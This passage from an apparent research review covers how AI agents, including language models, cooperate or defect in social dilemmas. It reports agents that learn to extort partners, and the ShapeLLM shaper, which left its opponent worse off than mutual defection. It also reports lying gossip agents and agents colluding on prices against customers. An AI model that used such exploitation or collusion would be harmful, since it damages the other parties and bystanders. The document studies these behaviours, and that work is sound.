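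The scores below are average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average over the four games after simulated selection.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
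| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Contracts and mediation worked best, and one good proposal was often enough because the players could vote for it. Contracts did better than mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a sensible mediator. The models usually explained their choices in terms of their own payoff, so their cooperation did not depend on generosity.

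Tewolde and colleagues modeled selection as users switching to whichever model earned more. All six models began with equal shares of the population. Each of the 1,000 steps multiplied a model's share by e^(0.1 × its payoff), then rescaled the shares to add up to one. If one model earns a point more than another at every step, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5% per step, so after 50 steps its share is nearly 150 times the other's.

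Without a mechanism, this process eliminated the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it eliminated models that defected or handled the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff but finished second from last, because it did much worse as the mix of models changed. The method couldn't be applied to reputation because it needs a payoff for each match-up, and under reputation the players keep changing partners.

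These three mechanisms therefore held up under selection, but the process chose among six fixed models and trained none of them, so it could not produce a way of exploiting a mechanism that none of the six already used. Training an agent on its own payoff would be a harder test. If a contract gives cooperation a higher payoff than defection whatever the others do, even such an agent has no reason to defect once the contract is in force, though it could still push for terms that favour itself.

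Bargaining over terms seems to matter. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. The margins of error are wide, but a group can evidently reach a high total while leaving one member worse off.

### Reputation and gossip

The weak results for reputation are puzzling. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, they tended to cooperate more when they saw fewer past rounds or when the game was more likely to end soon, although a good reputation should matter less in a shorter game.

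Part of the difficulty is that a record of actions is hard to interpret. An agent that refuses to help a defector punishes it and also keeps what it would have given up by helping. Such refusals could solve the second-order free-rider problem if observers could distinguish them from defection, but that requires knowing what the partner had done. The fuller records in *CoopEval* included that information, yet the models did worse with them.

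*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets agents pass on judgements as well as facts. In its donation game, a donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Agents alternate between the roles, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. After each decision, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

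Suppose donors help only agents with no reported refusals. An agent that gives now loses c and receives b at the next step, discounted to γb. Giving is therefore worthwhile if γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. If c is 1 and b is 5, γ must be at least 0.2. The argument fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to give in that round, so a good reputation has no value in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out giving in every earlier round.

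Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models in a game with no known last round and γ = 0.99. Without gossip, the four reasoning models never gave, and only two of the four ordinary chat models did: GPT-4o mini 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% for Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode. When the last round was known, the reasoning models mostly did not give even with gossip, as the theory predicts. Some chat models kept giving against their own interest.

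The wording of the messages seems to matter. When agents could send only a 0 or a 1, cooperation fell sharply unless Zhu and colleagues told them what the digits meant, and even then several models did worse than with free text. But gossip alone may not explain why reputation worked so much better here than in *CoopEval*. The donation game is simpler than most of the *CoopEval* dilemmas, and future payoffs counted for much more.

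Gossip also lets agents lie. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars on average, because they checked the messages against their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept defecting. But two liars are a mild test. No pair meets twice in this game, so an agent knows only a few others first-hand, and a larger group of liars could supply most of what it hears about the rest.

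## Reciprocity, extortion and agents that anticipate each other's learning

Two players who meet repeatedly may be able to cooperate without adding fines, contracts or gossip to the game, because each can reward or punish the other through its later moves, as John Nash pointed out about the RAND experiment. However, independent learners rarely find this kind of cooperation, and an agent that learns to influence its partner may use that influence to take the larger share of the payoff.

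### How repetition makes cooperation stable

The best-known way to reward and punish a partner is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before, either because the agent discounts later rewards or because the game continues only with probability γ. Tit-for-tat reacts only to the agent's last move, so the agent has only three plans to compare.

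| Plan against tit-for-tat | Payoffs | Total | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3 / (1 − γ) | 6 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + γ / (1 − γ) | 6 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5 / (1 − γ²) | 6.7 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

Cooperating is at least as good as always defecting once γ reaches 1/2, and at least as good as alternating once γ reaches 2/3. Above 2/3, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, and both earn 3 per round.

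This is one equilibrium among infinitely many. Under the folk theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs they could reach together, provided each gets more than it can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting, so an equal split of 3 and 3 qualifies, as does an unequal one such as 3.7 and 1.9. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so repeating the game makes cooperation possible but doesn't by itself make it likely.

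Tit-for-tat became famous when it won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists four properties that Axelrod saw in successful strategies. They never defect first, they retaliate, they forgive, and they are easy to understand. The paper also notes that one mistaken defection can set off a long series of retaliations. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting, with an average payoff of 2.5 each, until another mistake occurs. If every move has the same small chance of coming out wrong, in the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average only 2.25. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) later ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds.

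### Why independent learners still defect

An agent gains from cooperating only if its partner already reciprocates. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and with probability b after it defects. If the partner is currently as likely to cooperate as not, cooperating lowers the agent's expected payoff by 1.5 in this round. It also raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by a − b. The partner's cooperation in that round adds 4 to the agent's payoff if the agent defects (5 instead of 1) and 3 if it cooperates (3 instead of 0). Even with no discounting, cooperating now therefore raises the agent's total expected payoff over the two rounds only if a − b is above 0.375 when the agent defects next, or above 0.5 when it cooperates next.

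Two agents that start with random policies seldom react to each other that strongly. Both get more reward by defecting, and as they learn to defect in every situation, they lose whatever reciprocity they started with.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with agents whose policies consisted of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. Tit-for-tat was an equilibrium at γ = 0.96, but pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs. These learners had exact information about how each change in their own policy would affect their reward, which rules out noise as the cause. Foerster and colleagues attribute the result to each learner treating the other as a fixed part of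 the environment.

### Extortion

For three decades, the lesson that most people drew from Axelrod's tournaments was that fair strategies do best in repeated games. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can also enforce an unfair division. Their extortion strategies look only at the previous round. With the standard payoffs and an extortion factor of 3, one such strategy works like this:

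| Previous round (own move first) | Probability of cooperating next | Change from the previous move | Own surplus minus 3 × partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated (CC) | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated (CD) | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated (DC) | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected (DD) | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

A player's surplus is its payoff minus P, the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1. In the third column, a previous cooperation counts as 1 and a previous defection as 0, so the change after CC is 11/13 − 1, or −4/26.

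Press and Dyson proved their result with determinants, but the table allows a shorter argument. Over a long game the extorter's rate of cooperation settles, so the changes in the third column must average zero. Each entry in the third column is 1/26 of the entry beside it, so the last column must also average zero. The extorter's average surplus is therefore three times its partner's, whatever the partner does.

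Take a partner that always cooperates. Only CC and DC can then occur. The extorter leaves CC with probability 2/13 and returns to it from DC with probability 7/26, so it spends 7/11 of the rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. It earns

3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73

and its partner earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Subtracting 1 from each leaves surpluses of 30/11 and 10/11, which is three to one.

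| Partner's behaviour | Extorter's average | Partner's average | Surpluses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 and 0.91 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.56 and 0.52 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

The partner's best reply is to cooperate fully, although this helps the extorter even more. A partner that simply adjusts its strategy to earn more will therefore end up being extorted. Press and Dyson simulated such a partner against an extorter with a factor of 5, and all ten runs ended in full cooperation, with average payoffs of 3.94 for the extorter and 1.59 for the partner. The extorter can't demand everything, because as the factor grows, the partner's best payoff falls towards 1 and the partner has less reason to cooperate. A factor of 1 gives a family of fair strategies that includes tit-for-tat.

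A partner that understands the situation can refuse, giving up its own small surplus in the hope that the extorter will settle for less. Players can do the same in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Refusal works only if the extorter notices it and can change its strategy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, paired people with computer players in the laboratory and found that extortion could earn a player more than generosity.

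Two fixed extorters do badly against each other. If each has to earn three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero. The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this point in an online exchange with Press and Dyson, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). They concluded that extortion is self-defeating once it spreads through a population, and that only strategies that let the partner earn as much as oneself can last.

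### Shaping what the other agent learns

Extortion works on learners because their reward rises as they cooperate more. Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour to influence what another agent learns. Foerster and colleagues turned this into a learning rule called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness).

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. An ordinary, or naive, learner takes a small step in the direction that increases its own reward:

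θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁V₁ lists how V₁ changes with each number in θ₁, and δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the reward it will have after its partner's next step. It assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η and maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses in its account of the method, the partner's step Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁. An agent that only predicted the step would reply to it, whereas a LOLA agent tries to change it. The resulting rule has one extra term:

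θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in its partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would change its partner's learning update.

A simplified case shows how the extra term can reverse the direction of learning. Let agent 1 cooperate with probability r if its partner cooperated in the previous round, and defect otherwise. Let the partner cooperate with probability q in every round. With the standard payoffs, their average rewards per round are

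V₁ = 1 − rq + 4q − rq²

V₂ = 1 − q + 4rq − rq²

Suppose r = 0.2 and q = 0.5. Raising r changes V₁ at a rate of −q − q² = −0.75, so a naive learner becomes less willing to reciprocate. But agent 1 would gain 3.6 per unit increase in q, and each unit increase in r raises the partner's incentive to cooperate by 3. If η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × 3.6 × 3 = 1.08. Adding this to −0.75 gives +0.33, so a LOLA agent becomes more willing to reciprocate.

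In the full experiment, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06, close to the −1 that full cooperation earns. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner with each other. The table gives the average reward of the agent named in the first column.

| Agent | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

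LOLA earns more than a naive learner would with the same partner, whichever partner that is, so a self-interested designer would choose it. A naive learner paired with LOLA earns less than LOLA does, but still more than it would with another naive learner.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) also uses the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. Any coin is worth 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time. This version of LOLA had access to its partner's parameters, which a real opponent would be unlikely to allow. When the agents had to estimate each other's policies from observed moves, the figure fell to about 60%.

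### Later shaping methods

LOLA looks only one step ahead and assumes a particular learning rule. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) has neither limitation. It treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game and uses reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that yields the most reward overall. Dharna and colleagues report that M-FOS agents surprised the researchers who built them by arriving at extortion strategies unprompted.

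Another method, Advantage Alignment, builds reciprocity into the update. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), it multiplies the other agents' advantage from an action by a discounted sum of how much better than expected the agent has done so far, then adds the result to the agent's own advantage. This makes an action that helps the others more likely when the agent has done better than expected, and less likely when it has done worse. The method also works with more than two agents.

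*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that predicts how its partner will respond to each of its possible actions, without modeling how the partner learns. The agent estimates the partner's interests by putting itself in the partner's place. It learns one policy with this estimate added to its own reward and another with the estimate subtracted, then switches between them according to how cooperative the partner is. A single such agent could teach ordinary learners to cooperate where they would otherwise have ended up defecting.

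The newest method searches for the learning rule itself. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network called DUOS to update an agent's policy after every 20-round match, using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. When DUOS played a naive learner in the standard prisoner's dilemma, both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. These rates imply that the naive learner was earning about 0.6 per round, less than the 1 it could have had by always defecting. When Lee and colleagues reran the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS must have drawn it into cooperating by changing its policy over the course of the matches. Two copies of DUOS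 playing each other cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds.

That last result is less surprising than it looks, because when DUOS trained against copies of itself, it was rewarded with the average of both players' rewards, which removes the dilemma from those games. The result shows that one learning rule can produce different behavior toward different partners, but it provides little evidence about whether purely selfish training would produce the same cooperation.

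### From mutual extortion to cooperation

If shaping a naive learner leads to extortion, it is puzzling that two LOLA agents cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain this cooperation with three linked findings. They call an agent learning-aware if it accounts for how its partner's policy changes from one game to the next.

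1. A learning-aware agent that trains against naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts out by always defecting.
2. When two agents that have learned extortion train against each other, both become cooperative.
3. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents learns to cooperate from the start. A group of learning-aware agents alone stays in mutual defection.

The second finding is consistent with Sigmund and Nowak, who considered players whose strategies are fixed. Two copies of the factor-3 strategy do get stuck in mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. But if one of them starts to cooperate occasionally, the two payoffs in the affected rounds add up to 5 or 6 instead of 2, and under the other's strategy the cooperating player receives a quarter of the increase. Each player therefore gains by cooperating a little more, and a learner adjusts its strategy in that direction.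 Because both players face this incentive, neither keeps an advantage over the other.

The third finding explains why naive learners have to be present. An agent discovers the value of reciprocity by observing another agent respond to it. In a group where all the agents adjust slowly, no agent observes another learning, so none gets evidence that a different policy would change its partners' behaviour. In the mixed group, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

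LOLA fits the same account. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. If the modeled learner takes only a few steps, it stays close to the real partner, which is itself trying to extort. If it takes many steps, it drifts away, and each agent tries to extort a naive learner that no longer resembles its real partner. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents with a short look-ahead cooperated, while agents with a long one earned low rewards. The agents with a long look-ahead had not simply learned to defect, since a policy taken from the end of their training extorted a fresh naive learner.

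These results come from tiny policies with exact gradients, but Meulemans and colleagues also reproduced the pattern with neural networks in the prisoner's dilemma and a two-player version of Cleanup. In Cleanup, learning-aware agents got naive ones to do more of the cleaning, but shared it more evenly when paired with each other.

### Cooperation from varied partners

Meulemans artificially divided agents into two classes, naive and learning-aware. Weis and colleagues asked whether one kind of agent could be both. Their sequence models adapt quickly to a partner within a game, as naive learners do, and slowly through training.

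In Weis and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent scores 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting its partner and −1 for being exploited. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy defined by five randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, an ordinary actor-critic and a new method in which the agent learns to predict whole games and chooses its moves by simulating 15 rounds ahead. With both methods, the agents converged to cooperation across 10 random seeds.

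They then changed the training in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection:

- **Known partners.** At the start of each game, the agent learned whether it faced another learner or, if not, the exact probabilities of the fixed strategy. It no longer had to work out its partner's behaviour from the moves.
- **No fixed strategies.** The agents trained only against other learners, so they had little reason to become good at adapting to a partner.

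Both results support the idea that cooperation depends on adapting within the game. Weis and colleagues also tested the intermediate steps. They froze the weights of an agent that had learned to adapt to fixed strategies, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two such extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, both within games and over training.

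The last step was less reliable than the main result suggests. Extorters trained with the predictive method settled into cooperation, but actor-critic pairs sometimes fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. Every game also had exactly 100 rounds. In theory, a known last round undermines cooperation all the way back to the first, but Weis and colleagues say that their small networks behave as if the game had no end. More capable agents might learn to count the rounds and stop cooperating.

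They suggest that large language models could come to cooperate in the same way, since they already adapt to their context and have been exposed to very varied behaviour. This is plausible, but the experiments by Kwon and colleagues cast doubt on how far language models adapt to rewards in particular. If a model mostly continues the pattern in its context, a partner could still influence it, but more by setting an example than by making threats.

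### A language model that exploits its opponent

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) obtained the opposite outcome in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They trained two copies of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. One copy, the opponent, saw the previous round and updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of all outcomes over five successive episodes and updated only after the fifth. Its training therefore rewarded it for the effect of its moves on the opponent's learning. They call the method ShapeLLM.

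| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The shaper earned almost the maximum payoff of 4, and its opponent earned far less than it would have by always defecting. The result held across five random seeds and against opponents that initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. A naive learner that received counts of the outcomes within the current episode gained no advantage, so this extra information was not enough by itself.

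This goes beyond anything in Press and Dyson. With these payoffs, an extortion strategy can earn at most 3.67 against a full cooperator, and it never makes its partner worse off than mutual defection. A player that has found its best reply to a fixed policy earns at least 1, because it can always defect, so an opponent earning 0.10 has not found its best reply. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The opponent was apparently slow to adjust to this last change. DUOS pushed its naive partner's payoff below 1 in a similar way.

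Extortion exploits a learner's pursuit of its own reward, whereas ShapeLLM exploits the learner's slow adaptation and limited memory. A learner that adapted faster and remembered more would presumably escape ShapeLLM's influence. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the payoffs after training had ended, so their figures cannot show whether the opponent would have recovered if it had kept learning.

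One small model answering with a single token is also a poor guide to how current language-model agents behave. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 cooperated in 95.4% of their moves over five rounds with the standard payoffs. When the group included agents disposed to defect, the rate was 83.0%, counting the defectors' own moves. But those agents were not updating their weights, and a shaper would look for agents that start out ready to cooperate.

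Shaping need not harm the opponent. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave the shaper a payoff of 6 for mutual cooperation, leaving the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The pair then cooperated almost all the time, and the shaper earned 5.88 and the opponent 2.86. In a stag hunt, pairs of naive learners averaged 1.30 each, but both players earned 3.96 when one was a shaper.

### What decides between the two outcomes

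Weis and colleagues and Garcia Segura and colleagues used different models, payoffs and training methods, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate a cause. The experiments of Meulemans and colleagues are more informative because the same agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another. The difference was whether the partner could shape them in return. The ShapeLLM opponent could not do this because its training counted rewards only within a single episode, so it had no way to learn that its behaviour affected the shaper's later policy.

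To cooperate, evenly matched agents also need experience of partners that visibly respond to them. Groups of only learning-aware agents defected, and so did Weis and colleagues' agents when they had no fixed strategies to practise against.

Extorters probably need experience of each other, too. Lee and colleagues ran tournaments that included M-FOS and a related method called SHAPER, both of which had trained only against naive learners. In the game of chicken, where two players who both drive straight get nothing, both methods drove straight and had the lowest scores of all against their own copies. Extorters become cooperative by learning against other extorters, and if they first meet after training has stopped, they may both do badly.

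An obvious next experiment is to give both language models in ShapeLLM the shaper's memory and slow updates, then add naive or fixed opponents to their training. If Meulemans and colleagues are right, two shapers trained only on each other should defect, and adding the other opponents should make them cooperate.

### Whether cooperation under threat is fair or stable

An extorted player is not necessarily worse off than without the extorter. In the worked case it earns 1.91, compared with 1 under mutual defection, and Foerster and colleagues' naive learners also gained from meeting LOLA. Judged by total or average payoff, this would look like successful cooperation. The two useful benchmarks are what a player could guarantee itself alone and what an equal split would give it, here 1 and 3. Extortion leaves the partner's payoff between these benchmarks, whereas ShapeLLM left its partner's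 payoff below both.

When mutual extortion turns into cooperation, the split is roughly equal, but the agents in these experiments also had equal power, with the same design, payoffs and amount of memory. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect an equal split when power is unequal. An agent that can look further ahead, or commit first and ignore all protest, may well be able to get a larger share. The naive learners are an extreme example of weaker partners, and it would be useful to know how the split changes when one agent has only a slight advantage.

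Tit-for-tat makes the players' payoffs equal but doesn't ensure that they are high. Press suggested a different arrangement in the online exchange. A player can fix its partner's average payoff at any level from 1 to 3, whatever the partner does. For example, cooperating with probability 1, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2 after CC, CD, DC and DD holds the partner at exactly 3. If both players agree to do this, neither can raise its own payoff by breaking the agreement, and either can punish the other by lowering its payoff. The arrangement is fair and leaves time to negotiate, but both players must understand it, and learners that merely follow their rewards do not.

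Stability is also uncertain. Foerster and colleagues found that an agent gained nothing by anticipating a LOLA partner's learning, and both agents did slightly worse. They took this as a hopeful sign that agents would not race to look ever further ahead, but warned that other kinds of search might still exploit LOLA. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that M-FOS has since outperformed LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that rests on equal power to retaliate can therefore break down when one side gets a better learning method.

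Most of this evidence comes from two-player games, in which it is clear who defected and whom to punish. Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players for that reason. In a group that shares a pasture, an agent that retaliates by overgrazing hurts everyone, including those who held back. Retaliation also fails to protect people who cannot retaliate. For example, two sellers can use the same threats to keep their prices high, and their customers cannot punish them because they are not players in the game.

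## How cooperative policies are tested

Most of the cooperating agents described so far played with partners they had trained alongside, or with copies of themselves. A high reward in that setting is weak evidence that an agent can cooperate in general, because agents that learn together can settle on a private convention, a way of coordinating that works only with partners who share it.

### A two-button example

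Suppose two players each press a red or a blue button without seeing the other's choice. Both receive 1 if the buttons match and 0 if they don't. In one training run, the players happen to press red slightly more often at first, so red earns each of them more, and they end up always pressing it. In a second run, the same thing happens with blue. Each pair scores 1 in every round, but if a player from one run is paired with a player from the other, both score 0.

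| | Second player from run 1 | Second player from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First player from run 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **First player from run 2** | 0 | 1 |

Two players pressing buttons at random would average 0.5, so training has made these players worse than random when they are paired with strangers. More training would not help, because each pair already gets a perfect score together.

Cross-play means pairing agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two runs as the average over both ways of mixing them:

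XP = ½ [J(first player from run 1, second from run 2) + J(first player from run 2, second from run 1)]

where J is the expected total reward. In the example the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 0. A gap this large means that the agents depend on conventions from their own training.

### Coordinating with strangers

In zero-shot coordination, several developers build agents independently and may agree beforehand only on a general learning rule, not on how to play any particular game. Their agents must work together the first time they meet. In ad hoc teamwork, a developer controls a single agent that has to work with whatever teammates it finds. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces ad hoc teamwork to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and credits Stone and colleagues with formally defining it in 2010.

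Other-Play is a learning rule for zero-shot coordination that stops agents from relying on differences between equivalent options. In the example, it would in effect swap red and blue at random for one of the players during training, so always pressing red would score only 0.5 on average. If there were also a grey button with a reward of 0.9 when both players press it, ordinary self-play could still settle on red or blue, which have a reward of 1. Other-Play would choose grey, because it is the only button that the swap leaves unchanged. The agents would score 0.1 less with their own partners, but could rely on 0.9 with strangers who learned by the same rule.

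Researchers usually test such learning rules by running one program several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in training. Real developers would write different programs, so this test might be too easy. Wolski and colleagues checked this by training 176 Other-Play policies with 22 versions of a program for a cooperative game called Yokai. They discarded 11 versions whose policies played badly even with their own partners. For the other 11, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions. Testing with one program therefore seems adequate, at least for Other-Play in Yokai.

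Two games dominate this research. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. A hint that a card is red can also mean "play it now", but only if both players follow that convention. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists adapting to new partners among the skills that Hanabi requires. In Overcooked, cooks in a cramped kitchen must divide the work without blocking each other, so their private conventions are about who does each task and which route each cook takes.

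*JaxAHT* (2026) compared methods for ad hoc teamwork in both games and in a foraging task, giving each method the same computing budget. No method was consistently best, and building a model of the teammate helped mainly when the task had distinct roles. It also found that training a new agent from scratch underestimates the best possible score with a given teammate. When researchers use that estimate as the maximum, agents may be further from good teamwork than their scores suggest.

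*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a newer version of Overcooked and tests agents separately on held-out partners and unfamiliar kitchens. The separation is useful because an agent that fails with a new partner in a new kitchen may be struggling with the kitchen rather than the partner.

### Language models at a first meeting

Language models learn conventions from their training data, which could make it easier for strangers to understand each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game called Cat & Dog, in which Alice sees an animal and Bob guesses what it is. Both players gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing any reward, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. She can also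 end the game for a reward of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

If Alice and Bob agree on what the light means, they earn 10. If Bob has to guess its meaning, he is right half the time and they average 0. With no agreement, Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees 10 − 5 = 5.

Pairs of different leading models averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", which worked when it was paired with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning. Some models turned on the light regardless of the animal, so it carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always removed the wall.

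Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy did not help either. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and turned on the light the rest of the time. It acted as though it and its copy shared a convention, but they had none. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

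In a small version of Hanabi, most failures occurred because one player relied on a convention that its partner did not follow. For example, one player would assume that every card mentioned in a hint was safe to play, but its partner did not limit hints to safe cards.

Hayler and colleagues also gave all the models a short shared principle, roughly that they should avoid any convention they could replace with an equivalent one. The models then consistently removed the wall. The principle is close to a verbal version of Other-Play, but it made the models too cautious. In games where they had time to establish a convention during play, they kept choosing the safe option instead.

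### Melting Pot

In Cat & Dog, both players always want the same thing. In a mixed-motive game, an agent also has to recognise when a stranger is exploiting it. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a test suite that covers such games along with purely competitive and purely cooperative ones. The protocol works as follows:

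1. Choose a substrate, which is the world without its inhabitants: the map, the objects and the rules. Cleanup and Commons Harvest are two of the substrates.
2. Train the agents to be tested, called the focal population, in that substrate. They can practise there as much as they like and by any method, but only with one another.
3. Separately, train a background population of agents with chosen habits. One background agent in Cleanup, for example, cleans only when others do.
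4. Put members of both populations into the substrate. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority.
5. Run the episodes with no further training, and average the rewards of the focal agents alone.

Resident mode mainly tests whether a group keeps cooperating when a few strangers are present, and visitor mode mainly tests whether an agent can adapt to the customs of others. Another mode fills every place with copies of one policy. This shows whether the policy has specialised in one role, because if all seven agents only clean, for example, nobody picks the apples.

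Leibo and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the worst agent in each test received 0 and the best received 1. They compared agents trained on their own rewards with agents trained on the group's average. In a stag hunt and another coordination game, two of the learning methods scored about as well in training with either reward. With strangers, the agents trained on group reward scored closer to random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors exploited them. In Cleanup, however, only agents trained on group reward did significantly better than random.

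*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 test scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues leave the background agents out of the main score because a total over all agents would always be zero in a zero-sum game, so the same measure would not work across the whole suite. But the main score can then rise when focal agents harm background agents. Suppose two focal agents and one background agent could share a territory and earn 10 each. If the focal agents instead remove the background agent and earn 15 each, their score rises from 10 to 15 while the background agent's reward falls from 10 to 0. Agapiou and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the background agents' rewards as well.

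### The Melting Pot contest

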